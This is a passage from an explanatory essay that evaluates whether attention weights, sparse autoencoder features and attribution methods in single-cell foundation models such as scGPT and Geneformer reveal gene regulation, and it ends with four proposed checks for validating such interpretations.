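The second failure is a particular risk for scGPT and Geneformer, foundation models trained on the gene activity of about 33 million and 30 million cells respectively. Geneformer receives a list of each cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity levels themselves. Both learn by predicting some of a cell's genes from others, without labels showing which genes control which.

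A model can do this task well by learning which pairs of genes tend to be active together, even if neither gene controls the other. Both may simply be typical of the same kind of cell.

Both models use a technique called attention. In each layer, several units called heads update every gene's list of numbers by mixing in numbers from other genes, and an attention weight sets how much each other gene contributes. The developers of both models presented these weights as a way to map gene regulation, with a high weight between two genes suggesting that one regulates the other.

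### What the attention weights show

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this idea with 37 analyses in four cell types. The main analyses used experiments on leukaemia cells in which a laboratory had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. For each of 280 such genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention weights and checked whether the activity of the highest-ranked genes had changed.

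The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed gene ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Suppose turning down a gene changes two of five other genes. There are six ways to pair a changed gene with an unchanged one, and if the changed gene ranks higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

Attention scored 0.704, and the ordinary correlation between two genes' activity, which requires no foundation model, scored 0.703. Three simpler baselines scored between 0.81 and 0.88: a gene's average activity, how much its activity varies between cells, and how often the measurement fails to detect it. These baselines don't depend on which gene the laboratory turned down, so they produce the same ranking every time. They probably do well because some genes respond to almost anything, and because a change is easier to detect in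 some genes than in others.

Kendiukhov tested whether attention added anything to the baselines by training a classifier on 559,720 pairs, each made up of a perturbed gene and another gene. The classifier scored 0.895 using only the three simple properties, and adding attention changed the score by −0.0004.

In retinal cells, adding attention to the simple properties raised the score by only 0.0001. Attention by itself scored 0.748, below the 0.866 for variation alone. It beat correlation, which scored 0.658, because it was a better proxy for the simple properties.

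Kendiukhov also looked for heads that might hold regulatory knowledge, using TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and the genes they control. Switching off the 50 heads (of 324) that best matched TRRUST lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, a difference that could be due to chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that look regulatory matter less than random ones. If so, calling them regulatory misdescribes the model.

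I think this is the weakest part of the study. The starting score of 0.704 is for the attention weights in layer 13. If Kendiukhov took the later scores from that layer too, switching off heads in the layers after it could not have changed them, and the match with TRRUST is strongest in the late layers.

The evidence that attention reflects only joint activity is also mixed. In one analysis, correcting for each gene's general activity reduced attention's AUROC for recovering TRRUST pairs from 0.66 to 0.54, but the paper also reports that 97 per cent of the TRRUST signal survives such a correction. For the journal version of July 2026, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov narrowed the subtitle to the well-supported claim that attention adds nothing to simple gene properties when predicting which genes a perturbation affects.

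The tests also lack a positive control. No existing method reliably recovers cause and effect between genes at this scale, so Kendiukhov could not check whether the tests would detect regulatory information if attention contained it.

### An atlas of 107,000 features

Attention is only one part of these models. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest activity and checked whether they shared an entry in any of five databases of pathways, interactions and regulation. About 52 per cent of Geneformer's features and 31 per cent of scGPT's had a match. For example, the top genes for one Geneformer feature include *CDK1* and *CDC20*, which help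 cells divide.

Such percentages are more informative with a baseline. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that in another model, AIDO.Cell, about 64 per cent of autoencoder features matched a biological label, compared with about 34 per cent of the model's raw activations. The autoencoder increased the share of matches, but many labels would have been found without it.

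Kendiukhov then tested whether the labels describe what Geneformer does. If they do, setting a feature to zero should mainly affect the predictions for the genes its label covers. Among 50 well-labelled features, the median effect on those genes was 2.36 times the effect on other genes, and for six features it was more than ten times as large. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so the effect was about the same on both groups of genes. Kendiukhov thinks this is because the real activity levels were no longer available, so every gene had to be given the same value in the test. There is therefore some evidence that the labels describe what Geneformer does, but not yet that they describe what scGPT does.

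Kendiukhov next tested regulation by giving Geneformer cells in which a laboratory had turned down one of 100 genes, 48 of them transcription factors listed in TRRUST. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes. But the features that changed matched the factor's known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors. Geneformer's features usually reflect a change in the cell, but they rarely show which genes a transcription factor controls.

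The first autoencoder was trained only on leukaemia cells, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of tissues. This time five factors passed, none of them among the three that had passed before. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer and not in the autoencoder's training data. The low totals fit that conclusion, but because the two sets don't overlap, even these few successes may be due to chance.

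The test was also hard to pass because Kendiukhov used only 20 cells for each perturbed gene, an average of 2.54 features changed, and TRRUST contains only a fraction of the real regulatory relations. Geneformer may therefore encode somewhat more about regulation than the result of three in 48 suggests.

Kendiukhov gives a more favourable account of later work in a blog post, *sparse autoencoders for single cell models*. Switching off one feature and recording which others change gives a map of how features affect one another. Among links where both features have labels, 53 per cent join features that share a label. Geneformer and scGPT also have many similar links, so the links are unlikely to be peculiar to one model. But both models learned from the same kind of data, so they may have picked up the same misleading correlations. Kendiukhov still thinks that models of this generation do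 not learn regulatory networks.

The post also reports that strengthening certain features makes Geneformer's representation of a cell more mature. This intervention changes only the model, so a biologist would still have to find a corresponding change that makes a living cell mature.

*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports finding a map of blood-cell development inside scGPT and extracting it as a separate algorithm that is competitive with existing methods. This is good evidence that scGPT contains usable biological information. However, a map of which cells resemble earlier or later stages doesn't identify the genes that move a cell from one stage to the next.

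### A simulated network with known answers

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution instead of attention. An attention weight is the same whichever prediction a researcher wants to explain. Attribution traces one specific prediction back through the whole network, so it should be less likely to misrepresent the model.

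They first trained simple classifiers to identify a cell's type from the embeddings of scGPT and another model, Cell2Sentence. Biologists recognise many cell types by marker genes, and the attributions identified these markers far better than ranking genes by activity did. For subtypes of blood cells, the attributions matched the markers more closely when the classifier was right than when it was wrong. So the classifiers were using genes that biologists would also use.

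Regulation is harder to check because nobody knows the complete regulatory network of a real cell. The team therefore simulated cells with 128 genes and known connections, trained scGPT on them, and combined it with a second model to predict perturbations. Attributions to a gene's normal activity identified its direct targets somewhat better than chance, but didn't show whether the gene raised or lowered the targets' activity. The simulated measurements contained much more information about the network than any score from the model, so the model had not learned everything it could have.

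Biologists usually know only some of a gene's targets. To imitate this, the team marked the direct targets among only the six genes that changed most after each perturbation. The scores recovered these targets much better than randomly chosen genes. But they did not do significantly better on the true network than on networks with random connections in which every gene kept its original number of links. The scores were higher for genes that change a lot, but did not separate direct targets from the rest. A team that made only the first comparison could easily have concluded that the model had learned gene regulation.

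Another group's paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, also reports both biological and technical signals in scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation. A feature that represents a technical signal can describe the model correctly without describing cells. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) used simulated data to study how well autoencoders recover the variables that generated the data. Schuster found limits to this recovery, but also found features in real single-cell models that correspond to important biological processes.

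Interpreting a model can't recover regulatory knowledge that the model lacks, so it also matters how well these models predict the effects of perturbations. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, still describes it as an open question whether the models can beat simple baselines like those Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used.

### How much interpretations change

Two methods can give different accounts of the same model. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* describes a network trained on gene activity in blood, whose developers ranked the genes by importance in three ways. Genes with high attention weights tended to rank low on the measures of how much the predictions depended on each gene, with a correlation as strong as −0.57. The attention weights may have reflected a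 technical difference between samples. The data set was modest, but disagreement this systematic is hard to dismiss as noise, and opposite rankings can't both show what the predictions depend on.

The result can also depend on how researchers score the interpretation. When Kendiukhov increased the number of cells from 200 to 1,000, scGPT's top-ranked gene pairs matched TRRUST less well in all nine runs. But the AUROC for all pairs improved with more cells, so reporting only one of these measures would mislead readers.

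Retraining is a separate test, because equally accurate models may rely on different patterns. Five BPNet models trained on different parts of the data agreed about the spacing of motifs. There is less evidence of this kind for single-cell models. Kendiukhov retrained the autoencoder for the atlas but not Geneformer, because retraining Geneformer would take far more computing. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied only one perturbation model.

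### The argument for building mechanisms in

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, think the problem is the whole strategy of interpreting a model after training. They write that interpretability research is "about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Training rewards a model for correct predictions regardless of how it organises what it learns, so the model may contain no mechanism to find.

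Besides Kendiukhov's first study, they cite an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the orbits accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics, so even a perfect method of interpretation could not have found the law of gravitation in them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities from a complete account of a network's mechanisms towards work that can help AI safety sooner.

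Posner and colleagues propose "mechanistic world models" instead. Each mechanism would consist of some variables and a rule for how they change, and the model could reuse it in different systems. Training would favour a small number of simple mechanisms that combine to explain many observations. A model of cells might, for instance, use the same mechanism wherever a protein represses a gene.

Their examples show that an accurate model may lack the right mechanism, but not that it always will. BPNet learned the rule about Sox2 and Nanog without anyone building it in, and the rule held in living cells. Building in a mechanism doesn't guarantee that it is right either, since networks wired from pathway maps predicted about as well when researchers shuffled the connections. A mechanistic world model could learn a compact, reusable mechanism that is wrong, and biologists would need the same experiments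 to find out.

### When a model can answer a question about the world

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, are more optimistic, but only about some questions. They distinguish auditing a model, for example to find errors, from using it to learn about a phenomenon. An auditor may want to know how the model responds to impossible inputs, but a scientist usually needs answers about cases that can occur.

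They illustrate their method with the grades of Portuguese school students. In a linear model, each additional point in Portuguese raises the predicted mathematics grade by 0.77, so that coefficient has a clear meaning. A neural network that uses all the available information predicts better, reducing the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights have no such meaning. They therefore treat the network as a whole and proceed in five steps:

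1. State the question about the world precisely. Here it is what mathematics grade to expect from students with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Check that the best possible predictor could answer it, given enough knowledge of how the inputs vary together.
3. Choose a calculation that would give the right answer with the best predictor and nearly the right answer with a nearly perfect one. In this case, it averages the network's predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade.
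4. Estimate the result from real or realistic data.
5. Measure the uncertainty, both from having limited data for the calculation and from the fact that training again could produce a different network.

In the example, the answer was fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and much less certain outside that range, where there were few students. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between trained networks, so a scientist who studied only one network would have missed it.

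The second step rules out many questions that biologists care about. In the example of genes A, B and C, all three models predict that C has an activity of 10 in cells where A is on. Their predictions differ for what happens if someone switches off A alone, and no amount of data from untouched cells would show which prediction is correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that an ordinary predictive model generally shows only associations, but describe three situations in which it can help researchers learn about causes. In the first, the inputs cause the outcome and don't influence one another. In the second, the data include enough of the other relevant variables to separate a cause from a correlation. In the third, researchers train the model on data from both untouched and perturbed systems, using a method that keeps its predictions accurate under new interventions.

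These conditions help explain why interpretation has worked better for DNA models than for single-cell models. The DNA sequence affects where a protein binds, and binding doesn't change the sequence, so the direction of cause is clear. In scGPT and Geneformer, the inputs and outputs are both gene activities, and either may cause the other. DNA models don't fully meet the first condition, though. Some motifs often occur together in the genome, so a model may assign the effect of one to the other.

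Like Oh's defence, the five steps apply most directly to supervised models. Freiesleben and colleagues note that unsupervised learning lacks an equally clear standard for the best possible model.

### Four checks

Before treating an interpretation as knowledge about cells, researchers should put it through four checks:

1. Compare it with a baseline that lacks the information in question. For a claim about gene regulation, suitable baselines include each gene's average activity and variation, and a random network in which every gene keeps its number of connections. For autoencoder features, researchers can count how many of the model's raw activations match a label.
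2. Retrain the model from a different random start and on different parts of the data, then repeat the analysis. A second interpretation method is also worth trying. If equally accurate models give different answers, the data don't settle the question.
3. Intervene in the model by removing the feature or changing the input that supposedly matters. The right predictions should change, and unrelated ones should change much less. Researchers also need to confirm that the intervention could have affected the quantity they measure, which is the doubt about Kendiukhov's test of the attention heads.
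4. Change the same thing in a cell and measure the result.

The first three checks need only a computer, so they can eliminate many weak hypotheses before anyone spends money on an experiment. They can't replace the fourth, because the model C = 10A would pass an intervention on A in the computer, and retraining might produce it again if the training method favoured A.

The experiment should test a change for which rival interpretations predict different results. Switching off both A and B would not distinguish the three models, because they all predict that C falls to 0. With only A off, they predict values of 0, 10 and 5 for C. The researchers should write down the prediction beforehand, include a change that the model predicts will matter little, and publish failed predictions too, so that others can tell how often the method is right.
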